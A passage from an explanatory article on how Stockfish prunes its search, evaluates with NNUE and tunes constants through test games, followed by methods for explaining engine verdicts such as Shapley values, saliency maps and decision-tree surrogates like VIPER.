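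The assumption fails in zugzwang, where a player would be fine if allowed to pass but every legal move makes their position worse. For example, White might have a king on f5 and a pawn on e4 against Black's king on d4 and pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the opponent's, and whoever has to move must give up their pawn and lose. With White to move, a null-move search would let White pass, leaving Black to give up the pawn, and so would score the position as a win for White when it is a loss.

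Zugzwang mostly occurs in endings with few pieces, so Stockfish never tries a null move when the player to move has only a king and pawns. This exception covers the example but not the rarer cases with a knight or rook on the board. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, proposed a more general safeguard. When the null move suggests a cutoff, their program continues searching the position at reduced depth instead of cutting. At depths of 16 and above, Stockfish similarly searches the real moves to the reduced depth, with null moves switched off for most of that depth, and cuts only if this search also reaches beta.

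### Futility pruning

Futility pruning skips quiet moves when the player is so far behind alpha that a quiet move is unlikely to close the gap. If no good move has been found yet, Stockfish allows a gap of 146 units plus 116 for each ply it would still search the move. With two plies left, the allowance is 378, or 481 in some cases, so Stockfish skips the move if the network's score is 500 below alpha. It adjusts the number of plies for how well the move has done elsewhere in the search, so a quiet move with a good record is less likely to be skipped. Captures have a separate allowance that includes the value of the captured piece.

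The reverse rule applies to positions that are too good. Stockfish stops searching a position if its evaluation exceeds beta by about 110 units per remaining ply. At depth 5 the margin is 550, but only 330 if the player's evaluation has risen since their previous turn.

The original argument for such margins depended on handcrafted evaluators. In *Variable Depth Search*, Marsland and Björnsson describe cutting a move near the end of the search when the available positional factors cannot lift its score above alpha. Programmers could estimate how much those factors might add because they had written the weights themselves. With a network, nobody has worked out in advance how much moving one piece can change the output, so the margin is now a guess based on how much quiet moves usually change the score.

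A pruning rule can wrongly discard a quiet move that prepares a mate. For example, White may be a rook down but have a quiet queen move that threatens an unstoppable checkmate. If the network's score mainly reflects the missing rook, the rule can discard the queen move before the search reaches the mate. According to comments in Stockfish's code, limits on the depth at which these rules apply matter for finding mates.

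In August 2026 a developer tied one of those limits to the scores themselves. The change appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), part of a website's log of Stockfish's development versions. The limit became

13 + int(0.5 + 6 / (1 + (|eval| + |beta|)³ / 50,000,000,000)),

which is 19 plies in a balanced position, 16 when the two scores add up to about 3,700 units and 13 when they are extreme. Futility pruning thus reaches less far in lopsided positions, which are where forced mates tend to be. Two weeks later, *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) simplified the patch by introducing a variable named seekMate.

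### Late move reductions

If the moves are ordered well, the best one is probably among the first few, so late move reductions give later moves a shallower search. If a shallow search returns a score above alpha, the program searches that move again at greater depth.

In Stockfish, the rule applies from the second move on, at depths of 2 or more. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the depth and of the move's place in the order. Stockfish then makes many adjustments to it, measured in units of 1/1024 of a ply. An expected cutoff adds 2,784, or about 2.7 plies. If the remembered best move is a capture, the reduction for any move that isn't a capture grows by 1,171. Moves that have done well elsewhere in the search are reduced less. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, the classical method repeats the search at full depth, but Stockfish has had success adjusting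 the depth of the repeat based on the first result. The 2025 code adds a ply if the shallow search's score was well above the best so far, and subtracts one if it was barely better.

The rule fails on moves that look ordinary but whose benefit comes many plies later. For example, a quiet sacrifice might come twentieth in the move order and win material eight plies later. A reduced search of four plies covers the loss of the piece but not the later gain, so it returns a score below alpha and doesn't trigger the second search. But Stockfish repeats its whole search at increasing depths, and the reduced depth grows too, until the reduced search reaches the gain. Stockfish therefore finds the move late instead of missing it, much as Leela does with soft pruning.

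Late move pruning is harsher because Stockfish skips all remaining quiet moves after a certain number of moves. That number is (3 + depth²) / 2, or twice that if the player's evaluation is improving. At depth 4, the program stops considering new quiet moves at the ninth move, or at the nineteenth if the evaluation is improving.

### ProbCut, a margin fitted to data

Buro (1995) derived a pruning rule from measurements showing that scores from shallow and deep searches of the same position correlate strongly. A program can therefore use the shallow score to predict the deep one, and skip the deep search when its score would almost certainly fall outside the bounds. Buro tested the rule in Othello.

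The programmer searches many positions to both depths and fits a line:

deep score = a · shallow score + b + error,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error. During a game the program runs the shallow search, computes the prediction and cuts if it exceeds beta by a chosen multiple of σ. With σ at 50 centipawns, beta at 100 and a multiple of 1.5, the prediction must reach 100 + 1.5 · 50 = 175. If the errors follow a bell curve, a prediction of exactly 175 means that the deep search would have ended below 100 about 7 per cent of the time. A larger multiple makes mistakes rarer but saves less work.

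Andersson (1999) described the measuring step in *Re*, a forum post about the Othello program Zebra. Andersson took positions from all stages of the game, searched them with full alpha-beta and computed σ separately for each pair of depths, with the deeper search going up to 14 plies. Othello suits the method because it has few moves per position. Andersson counted between 6 and 18 in top games.

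A σ measured over many positions is an average over quiet positions and ones full of captures. In positions full of captures, which are common in chess, the shallow search is often badly wrong and the real error rate can be far above 7 per cent, while in quiet positions the same margin wastes effort. Stockfish's version of ProbCut considers only captures and queen promotions. The move must beat beta by 185 units, or 127 if the evaluation is improving, first in a search limited mainly to captures and then, if enough depth remains, in one about four plies shallower than normal. According to a comment in the code, this allows pruning "(almost) safely". However, the 185 is not a multiple of a measured σ, and no error rate is given for it.

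### The network inside the rules

Nearly all of these conditions compare a bound with the evaluator's score, so Stockfish needs a score for almost every position it reaches. On the fastest hardware, it searches more than 500 million positions per second, according to the Stockfish team's announcement of version 18. A network the size of Leela's would slow this search drastically. NNUE is fast because it is small and reuses most of its work from one position to the next.

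cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes an early version. Each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 64 king squares and 641 possibilities for the other piece (ten kinds on 64 squares, plus one left over), which makes 41,024 inputs. An input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 otherwise, so at most 30 are active at a time. The first layer stores 256 weights for each input and adds up those of the active ones. The program does this twice, once from each side's point of view.

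When a knight goes from f3 to e5, one input switches off and another switches on. Stockfish keeps the 256 sums from the previous position, subtracts the weights of the first input and adds those of the second. Only a king move forces it to rebuild the sums for that king's side, because every input there includes the king's square. An archived wiki page, *Stockfish NNUE*, lists the sizes of the remaining layers, which reduce the two sets of 256 numbers to 32, then 32 again, then a single score. These layers contain about 17,400 weights, compared with 10.5 million in the first layer, so nearly all of the weights are in the layer that needs little recomputation. Even with this saving, the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second, according to the same page, but Stockfish still played better.

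Later versions have larger first layers and more elaborate inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added pairs of pawns and dropped some redundant threat inputs. These inputs are close to the named features of the old handcrafted evaluation, but people now choose only the inputs, and training determines how much each one counts. Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish NNUE Dev* (2020) similarly argues that NNUE could never be free of human knowledge, because its architecture contains some.

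The first networks learned from Stockfish's own searches. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes training on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, which teaches the network to guess at once what a search would have concluded. A setting called lambda, written λ, mixes in the results of games:

target = λ · (expected score from the evaluation) + (1 − λ) · (game result).

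If λ is 0.7, the evaluation implies an expected score of 0.60, and the game ended in a draw, the target is 0.57. If λ is 0, the network learns only from game results.

The team now trains on Leela's evaluations instead, so Stockfish's evaluator is itself a surrogate, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, and people can't interpret either model. Closer imitation doesn't guarantee better play. On the page for the hobby project *sable chess net*, the developer compares two evaluators trained on the same teacher. The evaluator with a typical error of 130 centipawns did not outplay the one with 161, though the matches were too short to detect a small difference.

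### Constants chosen by playing games

Developers test every proposed change to Stockfish on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, by playing the changed version against the current one. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the statistics. Games are scored in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. After each batch, the system compares two hypotheses, for example a gain of zero and a gain of 2 points on a normalized Elo scale. It computes the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The test ends when this number reaches +2.94 or −2.94. Since 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 5 per cent under either hypothesis.

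A change must pass a test at a fast time control and then another at a slower one. In July 2026, a developer made the null-move reduction depend on how far the evaluation exceeds beta. *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) records that the new version scored 50.22 per cent in 85,504 fast games and 50.16 per cent in 205,800 slower ones. No coach could notice so small an advantage or predict it by reasoning about chess. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains that new networks must pass the same kind of test.

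Developers find good values for the constants with an algorithm called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It makes one version of the engine by nudging every constant randomly up or down, and a second by reversing every nudge. The two versions play a pair of games, and the constants shift slightly towards the winner's values. Developers don't need to know what any constant does. Each step takes only two games however many constants there are, but the steps are so noisy that tuning takes a great many of them. The Chessprogramming wiki (2018) traces the algorithm's best-known use in chess to Joona Kiiski, who introduced it for Stockfish in 2011.

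Developers have repeatedly changed the futility margin through this process. In April 2025, a developer removed a term equal to an eighth of the difference between the evaluation and beta (*Dev Builds » 20250426-2038*, 2025). Seventeen days later, another developer added a small term that depends on the same difference (*Dev Builds » 20250513-1826*, 2025). *Dev Builds » 20251101-1039* (2025) simplified the formula again, and *Dev Builds » 20260504-0630* (2026) made the allowance per ply change gradually between depths 1 and 10.

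| Change | Fast games | Slower games | Passed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term removed, April 2025 | 483,456 | 263,868 | No real loss |
| Similar term added, May 2025 | 203,136 | 100,356 | Gain |
| Formula simplified, November 2025 | 170,112 | 164,658 | No real loss |
| Gradual allowance, May 2026 | 208,448 | 208,938 | Gain |

Testing these four edits took 1.8 million games. The first edit passed even though the version without the term lost 268 more fast games than it won, and 28 more slower ones. Fishtest applies a looser standard to simplifications, which only need to avoid being clearly worse. Removing the term and then adding a similar one is consistent, since the form of the term and the constants around it had changed. But the log contains no chess-based explanation for either step.

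### A readable rule with an unexplained number

A written rule gives a complete explanation of any single cut. For example, Stockfish could have skipped a knight retreat because White's evaluation was 500 units below alpha, which exceeded the rule's margin of 378. This explains more than Leela's prior does, because it states a condition that someone can check and dispute.

The only reason to set the allowance at 116 per ply rather than 90 is the result of test games, which holds for one program at one speed. Comments in Stockfish's code mark constants whose effect changes with thinking time. According to one comment, a smaller or even negative value works better in fast games and a larger one in slow games. Nicholas Carlini found the same dependence when he ported Stockfish to a 200 MHz computer from the mid-1990s. In Carlini (2026), *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated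 Kasparov in 1996?*, a plain port reached about 2496 Elo at one second per move, and adjusting and tuning the program for the old machine raised that to 2846. The rules of chess had not changed, so the gain cannot have come from constants that are more accurate in general.

The same experiments show that the methods work in another program. Carlini took Crafty, a strong program from 1996 that had a rating of 1999 on that machine, and added an NNUE evaluator and modern search rules, including late move reductions. Its rating rose to 2718, while the unmodified Crafty reached 2614 on a modern processor. The gain combines the effects of the search rules and the network, but rules that help in a program they were not designed for must capture something about searching chess positions, even if their exact numbers do not.

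A rule can also work for a different reason from the one programmers give. The usual explanation for verification search, the extra search after a null move, is that it guards against zugzwang. A poster in the forum thread *What is verification search & what is it for?* repeats this explanation and adds that the search does little for playing strength because zugzwang is rare. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's original developers, held that verification search has almost nothing to do with zugzwang. Winning games shows that a rule helps, but it is compatible with both explanations. Deciding between them would require finding the positions where verification search overturns a cut and counting how many are zugzwang.

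ProbCut's figure of 175 comes closer to being justified, because it follows from an error that anyone can measure again on fresh positions. If the cuts are wrong 20 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 7, the model behind the figure is false. Futility margins could be justified in the same way if developers measured how often a skipped move would have beaten alpha. Fishtest doesn't require this measurement, and a margin with a higher error rate may well win more games because it saves more time.

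Players could not apply the rules at the board, because they would need the program's running records of which moves have done well as well as the network's score. The score also changes during the search. Stockfish corrects it using the errors it has found so far in positions with similar features, such as the same pawn structure, so the same position can pass a futility test early in a search and fail it later. A reader of the code can confirm that a score 300 above beta exceeds the null-move threshold of 190, but cannot learn from it why the network scored the position that high.

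## Crediting a verdict to pieces and named features

A common way to explain an evaluator's score is to divide it among pieces and features a player would recognize, such as the knight on d6, an extra pawn or an exposed king. Researchers can do this without looking inside the network. They either alter a single position and record how the score changes, or fit weights for named features to the scores of many positions.

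### Removing a piece and scoring again

One way to measure a piece's contribution is to remove it from the board, run the evaluator again and credit the piece with the difference. A developer added this to Stockfish in June 2021 as a board display with piece values. The code, copied in *nnue misc*, removes each piece except the kings in turn, scores the position with the network without any search, subtracts the result from the original score and puts the piece back.

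Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) gives the output for one position, in which the network put White 1.54 pawns ahead. White's queen was worth 12.4 pawns and Black's 5.04. Black's pawn on h4 counted 1.17 in White's favour, so the network's score for Black was better without it.

These values add up to 16.19, far more than the verdict of 1.54, because each one measures the loss of a single piece while all the others stay on the board, and pieces affect each other's worth. Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, printed in the same output, does equal the sum of its terms, but its verdict is different, with White a pawn behind.

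A developer removed the piece values from the display in April 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026) records the change without giving a reason.

Tang and colleagues applied the same subtraction to 12.3 million pieces from grandmaster games, using Stockfish 17 with a search 20 plies deep, and trained models to predict the values. A model given only a piece's type, colour and square was off by 78 centipawns on average, and one given the whole board was still off by 65. The first model valued any black bishop on g7 at 539 centipawns. The second valued a g7 bishop at 453 when it was stuck behind White's pawns and at 950 when it was on an open diagonal.

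Removing a piece can also produce an illegal position. If a black rook shields its king from a white bishop and it is White's turn, removing the rook leaves Black in check with White to move, which the rules don't allow. About 1 per cent of the values could not be computed, for this reason or because Stockfish's results varied between runs. Even if the position is legal, removing a queen without compensation may make it unlike those the network trained on, where the network's score is less reliable.

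### Sharing credit between pieces that work together

Two bishops are usually worth more than twice as much as one, because together they cover squares of both colours. If one bishop is worth 3 pawns and the pair 6.5, removing either bishop from the pair lowers the evaluation by 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 pawns. Crediting each bishop with that drop gives them 7 pawns in total, half a pawn more than the pair is worth. This method can also give too little credit. If either of two pieces is enough to stop a mate, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit even though removing both would allow the mate.

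Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by adding the pieces to the board one at a time in every possible order. A piece's credit is the average change in the score when it arrives. The bishop that comes first adds 3 and the other adds 3.5. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 3.25, and the two credits add up to 6.5. For n pieces and an evaluator f, the credit of piece i is

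φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other pieces. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i.

Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025), applied this to Stockfish. The kings always stay on the board. Because centipawn scores have no upper limit and forced mates need a special number, Spinnato converts them to winning chances with a curve on which a lead of 100 centipawns means 59 per cent. In the simplest example, White has rooks on e3 and e4 against a queen, which gives eight positions to score:

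| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning chances |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Rook on e4, queen | 27.7% |
| Rook on e3, queen | 28.3% |
| All three | 50% |

The e4 rook comes first in two of the six orders and adds 48.3 points. It comes last in two others and adds 21.7. In the remaining two, it adds 1.7 when only the other rook is already there and 26.0 when only the queen is. The average is (2 · 48.3 + 2 · 21.7 + 1.7 + 26.0) / 6 = 28 points. The other rook also gets 28 and the queen gets −56, so the credits sum to zero, as they should in a drawn position. Removing one piece at a time would give credits of 21.7, 22.3 and −49.7, which sum to −5.7 instead of zero.

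Shapley values always add up to the verdict, but they don't always show where a piece's credit comes from. In another of Spinnato's positions, White has a queen and a bishop against a queen and a rook, and the bishop pins Black's queen to the king. On a scale where a certain win is 1, the bishop gets 0.41 and the pinned queen gets −0.23, which is smaller in magnitude than the rook's −0.27. A bishop and king cannot win against a bare king, so the bishop's entire credit must come from its combinations with other pieces. The value doesn't show which combinations, so a player has to spot the pin to make sense of it.

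The computation doubles with every piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at around 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes about five minutes on a laptop, and samples up to 10,000 positions when there are more. The starting position has 30 such pieces and over a billion subsets. Spinnato also compares engines on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Using Stockfish's scores, the method credits a white rook with 0.41 and Black's queen with 0.30. Using Leela's, it credits both with 0.35. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, so some of the difference could be sampling error.

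Many of the subsets are also illegal positions. For these, Spinnato's program gives the turn to the other player, and if the position is still illegal, it scores it as a draw. Both repairs add made-up scores to the average. Even the legal subsets are mostly positions that could never arise from the game, and a piece's average credit over them may not match what would happen if it were captured now.

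Kings never receive credit, even when the best move is a king move. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* addresses this by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them. Its method did about as well as existing methods on 102 puzzles.

### Which pieces a move depends on

A player may want to know why the program chose a move, which is a different question from why it rates the position highly. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a method for explaining the choice of move. SARFA produces a saliency map, which colours each piece by its importance to the move.

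In their main example, Stockfish plays a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen would lower the score of every move, and removing a black pawn on c6 would make another bishop move attractive. Earlier methods marked both pieces as important, although neither matters to the trap.

SARFA first turns the scores of all legal moves into shares that add up to one, and measures how much the chosen move's share drops when a piece disappears. Call this drop Δp. It then measures how much the shares of the remaining moves change relative to one another, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and sets K = 1 / (1 + D). The piece's saliency is

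2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either number is low. Suppose that the bishop move has a share of 0.60. Without White's queen all moves lose equally, the share stays at 0.60 and the queen's saliency is zero. Without the knight the share falls to 0.15 and the other moves keep their proportions, so Δp is 0.45, K is 1 and the saliency is 0.62. Without the pawn the share also falls to 0.15, but only because one rival move jumps from 2 to 88 per cent of what the other moves have between them. D is then 3.1, K is 0.24 and the saliency drops to 0.32.

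Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. A piece the players had marked outranked an unmarked one in SARFA's map about 92 per cent of the time. They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club players rated between 1600 and 2000. Players solved 57 per cent without a map and 72 per cent with SARFA's, and took 67 seconds on average instead of 78. Maps from two earlier methods lowered the success rate to 41 and 25 per cent. (The article's text describes the worst of these maps as slightly better than none, which contradicts its own table.)

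The study shows that a good map helps players and a bad one can harm them, but it is weaker evidence that players understood the engine. SARFA starts from the engine's move, which in a puzzle is normally the solution, so its map also hints at where to look. The method cannot mark an empty square or an open file as important, because there is no piece to remove, and it tests only one piece at a time. Fritz and Fürnkranz proposed further adaptations to chess in *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021).

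### Testing the maps by playing on

In games, unlike in image recognition, a program can check which pieces mattered by playing on. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, used this check to test seven saliency methods on Breakthrough, a game in which both sides have only pawns and the first to get one across the board wins. The evaluator was a small network trained in the style of AlphaZero.

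Pálsson removed the piece that a method ranked highest or lowest, then had the program play the game out against itself. The player to move won 51 per cent of games from positions the network considered even. The table shows the results for four of the methods. LIME fits a weighted sum to the scores of many randomly altered copies of the position. The gradient method calculates how tiny changes in the network's inputs would affect the score.

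| Method | Wins without the top piece | Wins without the bottom piece |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 38% | 58% |
| Gradient | 49% | 52% |

The piece that the gradient method ranked highest hardly mattered. Single removal was best at finding a piece the player needed, unsurprisingly, since the test also removes a piece. Removing the piece with the lowest Shapley value helped the player. Pálsson attributes this to zugzwang, because a spare pawn can hurt its owner by changing who runs out of safe moves.

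Pálsson also checked how much importance each method gave, four plies before the end of a game, to the pawn that went on to win. On this measure, which involves no removal, LIME and Shapley values did best and single removal did worst. This is probably because removing one pawn changes little when either of two can win the race, as with the two pieces that can each stop a mate. So the same method can rank first or last depending on whether "important" means indispensable or about to decide the game.

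Pálsson then fitted a model that predicted a piece's saliency from named features. When saliency was measured with Shapley values, how far the pawn had advanced mattered about five times as much as any other feature. Unlike a single saliency map, which covers one position, this result holds across positions and is close to a rule a person could state: "advanced pawns matter most".

### Piece values fitted to many positions

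The traditional piece values are also general rules, and researchers can recover similar ones from a network. They collect many positions, count how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has, and find the weights that best reproduce the network's scores. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, derived values this way as part of a project on alternative rules for chess. Tang and colleagues quote those values and compare them with their own, which come from the typical effect of removing each kind of piece:

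| Source | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modenese school | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Fitted to AlphaZero | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Single removal, Stockfish 17 | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

AlphaZero learned without human games, yet the fitted piece values are close to those used by eighteenth-century players. Removing pieces gives similar values for knights and bishops but lower values for rooks and queens. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish's scores track the chance of winning. A player who loses a knight for nothing is already likely to lose the game, so losing a queen instead cannot reduce that chance in proportion to the queen's greater value.

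The fitting method can allow for this. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used the formula

value ≈ tanh(w₁ · pawns + w₂ · knights + w₃ · bishops + w₄ · rooks + w₅ · queens + b),

where each count is the difference between the two sides, b is a constant and tanh is a curve that flattens out near −1 and +1. Suppose that b is zero and a pawn has a weight of 0.2. An extra pawn then raises the value of an even position from 0 to 0.20. A queen weighted at 9.5 pawns raises it to tanh(1.9) = 0.96, which is only 4.8 times as much. The queen can therefore be worth 9.5 pawns inside the formula and about 5 in its output.

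The two methods also use different positions. In real games, a player who is down a queen often has some compensation, such as two rooks or an attack. The fit counts the rooks but not the attack, so its weight for the queen partly reflects the uncounted compensation that tends to accompany a missing queen.

### Named features and what they leave over

McGrath and colleagues repeated the fit with six features from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation: material, imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. They rescaled the features to the same spread, which makes the weights comparable, and fitted them to versions of AlphaZero's network saved during a million training steps.

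No feature had a reliable weight at the start. Material and space were the first to get one, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from about 32,000. Imbalance received a small weight at that point, which soon fell to almost nothing. The simple piece values settled near the usual scale at about 128,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, studied games between the saved networks before seeing any of these results. He judged that the network at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp. The 32,000-step network won all 100 games between the two. The network at 64,000 steps beat the 32,000-step network 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss, and Kramnik attributed the difference mainly to king safety. His judgments agree with the fitted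 weights, which is good evidence that the order is real, at least for the training run he examined.

A weight doesn't show how much of the verdict the features explain as a group, and the article's main text gives no such figure for AlphaZero. For Stockfish, Pálsson reports that the 13 terms of the handcrafted evaluation, reweighted to imitate the neural network as closely as possible, explain about 50 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The typical error is still 71 per cent of what it would be if one guessed the average score every time, because it scales with the square root of the unexplained variation.

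Pálsson also calculated Shapley values for the terms, treating each one as a player in place of a piece. The table compares how much the main terms contribute to the network's scores and to those of the handcrafted evaluation:

| Term | Neural network | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (how easily a lead can be won) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
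| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

Material dominates both columns. King safety contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's scores as to the handcrafted ones, but the table measures only agreement with one programmer-written formula for king safety, and the network may account for danger to the king differently. Pálsson found positions that suggest this. In two of them, the handcrafted evaluation scored an attack on the king as winning, while the network correctly scored the defender as better.

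Other disagreements show what the unexplained half contains. In one position, White can play a knight to f6 and attack Black's king and rook at once. In another, both sides race to promote a pawn, and Black wins because the new queen arrives with check. The network's score reflected both tactics without any search, whereas the handcrafted evaluation would need search to find them. Moving one pawn or king by a square could spoil either tactic while leaving most of the 13 terms nearly unchanged. Reweighting the terms would not help, because they lack the information needed to detect these tactics.

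Even the explained half is hard to divide among features, because features overlap. Suppose that in some set of positions every extra pawn comes with two extra legal moves. Then a rule that gives 100 centipawns per pawn and nothing for mobility fits exactly as well as one that gives 60 per pawn and 20 per move. We can't tell from the fit which rule the network uses, yet the two rules differ on how good it is to give up a pawn for mobility. Real features overlap less perfectly, but the weights in Samuel's checkers program were also unstable.

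A sum also gives each feature the same weight in every position. But an exposed king is far more dangerous while the opponent has a queen, and an extra pawn often fails to win when each side has just one bishop and the bishops are on different colours. One can add such conditions as separate features. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whose piece values Tang and colleagues also cite, counts the bishop pair separately and gives pieces different values at different stages of the game. However, 13 features already form 78 pairs and 286 triples, and a player could not add up that many terms during a game. Decision trees and small programs can also express such conditions.

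Fitted piece values come closest to a stated rule in the full sense because they are brief, apply to every position and are simple enough for a beginner to use. But they are often wrong about a particular position. If the program can score every subset, Shapley values exactly reproduce its verdict on one position, but a player can't use them to conclude anything with certainty about the next.

None of these explanations shows the order of moves. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish gives up its queen by capturing a pawn on h7. The map correctly highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The sacrifice works because Black's king must take the queen, and the rook then gives mate on h5 while the bishop covers the escape square on g6. There would be no mate if the rook moved first, but the map doesn't show which of the three pieces to move first.

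## Decision trees, programs and rule sets that imitate an evaluator

A decision tree, unlike a weighted sum, can make the effect of one feature depend on another. It starts with a question about the position, such as "Does the opponent have a queen?" Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a verdict. Every path to a leaf is a rule, such as "If the opponent has a queen and fewer than two pawns shelter the king, the position is bad."

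Decision trees, small programs and logical rules can all serve as surrogates for an evaluator, as does the weighted sum that Pálsson fitted to Stockfish's network.

### Fitting a tree and measuring its fidelity

To build a surrogate, a researcher collects positions, runs the evaluator on each one and records its output as a label. A learning algorithm then looks for a tree that reproduces the labels. The researcher measures the tree's fidelity on unseen positions and has it play games to test its strength.

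Most algorithms choose the questions one at a time, taking whichever reduces uncertainty about the labels the most. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the labels and p is the share of examples with each label. Suppose that a network rates 25 of 100 moves as good, which gives an entropy of 0.81. The question "Is it a capture?" separates 20 captures, 15 of them good, from 80 other moves, 10 of them good. The entropies of the two groups are 0.81 and 0.54, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.60. The question therefore gains 0.21. If no other question gains more, it goes at the top of the tree, and the algorithm repeats the procedure within each group. It usually stops at a depth set by the researcher, since deeper trees are more faithful but harder to read.

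A tree with 90 per cent fidelity, meaning that it picks the evaluator's move 90 per cent of the time, will depart from the evaluator about four times in 40 moves. If the departures are independent, the chance that it matches all 40 moves is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 per cent. That chance rises to 50 per cent at 98.3 per cent fidelity and 67 per cent at 99 per cent fidelity.

The effect of four departures from the evaluator depends on how much each one worsens the position. If each loses 5 centipawns, the game hardly changes, but a single departure that loses the queen usually decides it. Researchers also measure playing strength because a fidelity figure counts both kinds of departure equally.

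### Labelling the positions the tree reaches

When the tree departs from the evaluator's choice, it may reach a position that the evaluator would have avoided. If the training examples come only from the evaluator's own games, few of them resemble this position, so the tree is more likely to err again.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a game-playing program. VIPER first lets the original program play, records its moves and fits a tree to them. The tree then plays some games, and the original program labels every position the tree reached with the move it would have made there. VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and repeats. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

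This loop comes from an older method, DAGGER. VIPER adds a weight for each position s,

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of the position if the original program plays on, and Q(s, a) is the value if it first has to make move a. In a position where every move leads to an expected score between 0.50 and 0.55, the weight is 0.05. If the worst move leads to 0.05 instead, the weight is 0.50, and the position appears ten times as often in the training data. The tree therefore spends its limited number of questions on positions where a mistake is expensive.

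Bastani and colleagues show with an artificial example that an imitator's agreement with the original program can be a bad guide to its performance. A player starts in the middle of a corridor. The main prize lies down a side passage one step before the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The original program walks left and turns into the passage. An imitator that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the turning but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the original.

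They tested VIPER on the video game Pong, describing the ball and paddle with a few numbers instead of the screen image. A tree with 769 nodes matched the neural network's perfect score of 21 points. Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score. A score of 20 took 127 nodes with the weights and 3,459 without them.

In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a decision tree of only 31 nodes played 50 perfect games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks logical formulas to look for any starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail there, so the imitation had introduced the fault, which the 50 games had not revealed. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, with a safer action for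 such positions, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The check took less than five seconds, but nobody could do the same for a network the size of Leela's.

But a tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to follow. The 769 nodes consist of 384 tests and 385 outputs. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because people cannot do a deep tree's computation themselves, even though they can always list the conditions that led to an action. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents at once.

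Chess would also need different weights. Almost every chess position has some legal move that gives away the queen or allows mate, so the gap between the best and worst moves is large nearly everywhere. The gap between the best move and a typical one would better identify the critical positions.

### Tactics from self-play in 43 games

Pong has three actions, but chess has thousands of possible moves, and a decision tree with a separate output for each would be unreadable. One solution is to give the tree both a position and a move as input and have it rate the move.

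*Spatial state-action features for general games* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2023) develops yes-or-no questions about moves for Ludii, a system with over 1,000 games. Each question is a feature that equals 1 if a small pattern fits around the move and 0 if it doesn't. One pattern fits any move that completes or breaks a line of five black pieces. Another fits a pawn move that leaves an enemy pawn between two of the player's own. The patterns give locations relative to the move, so they work anywhere on the board.

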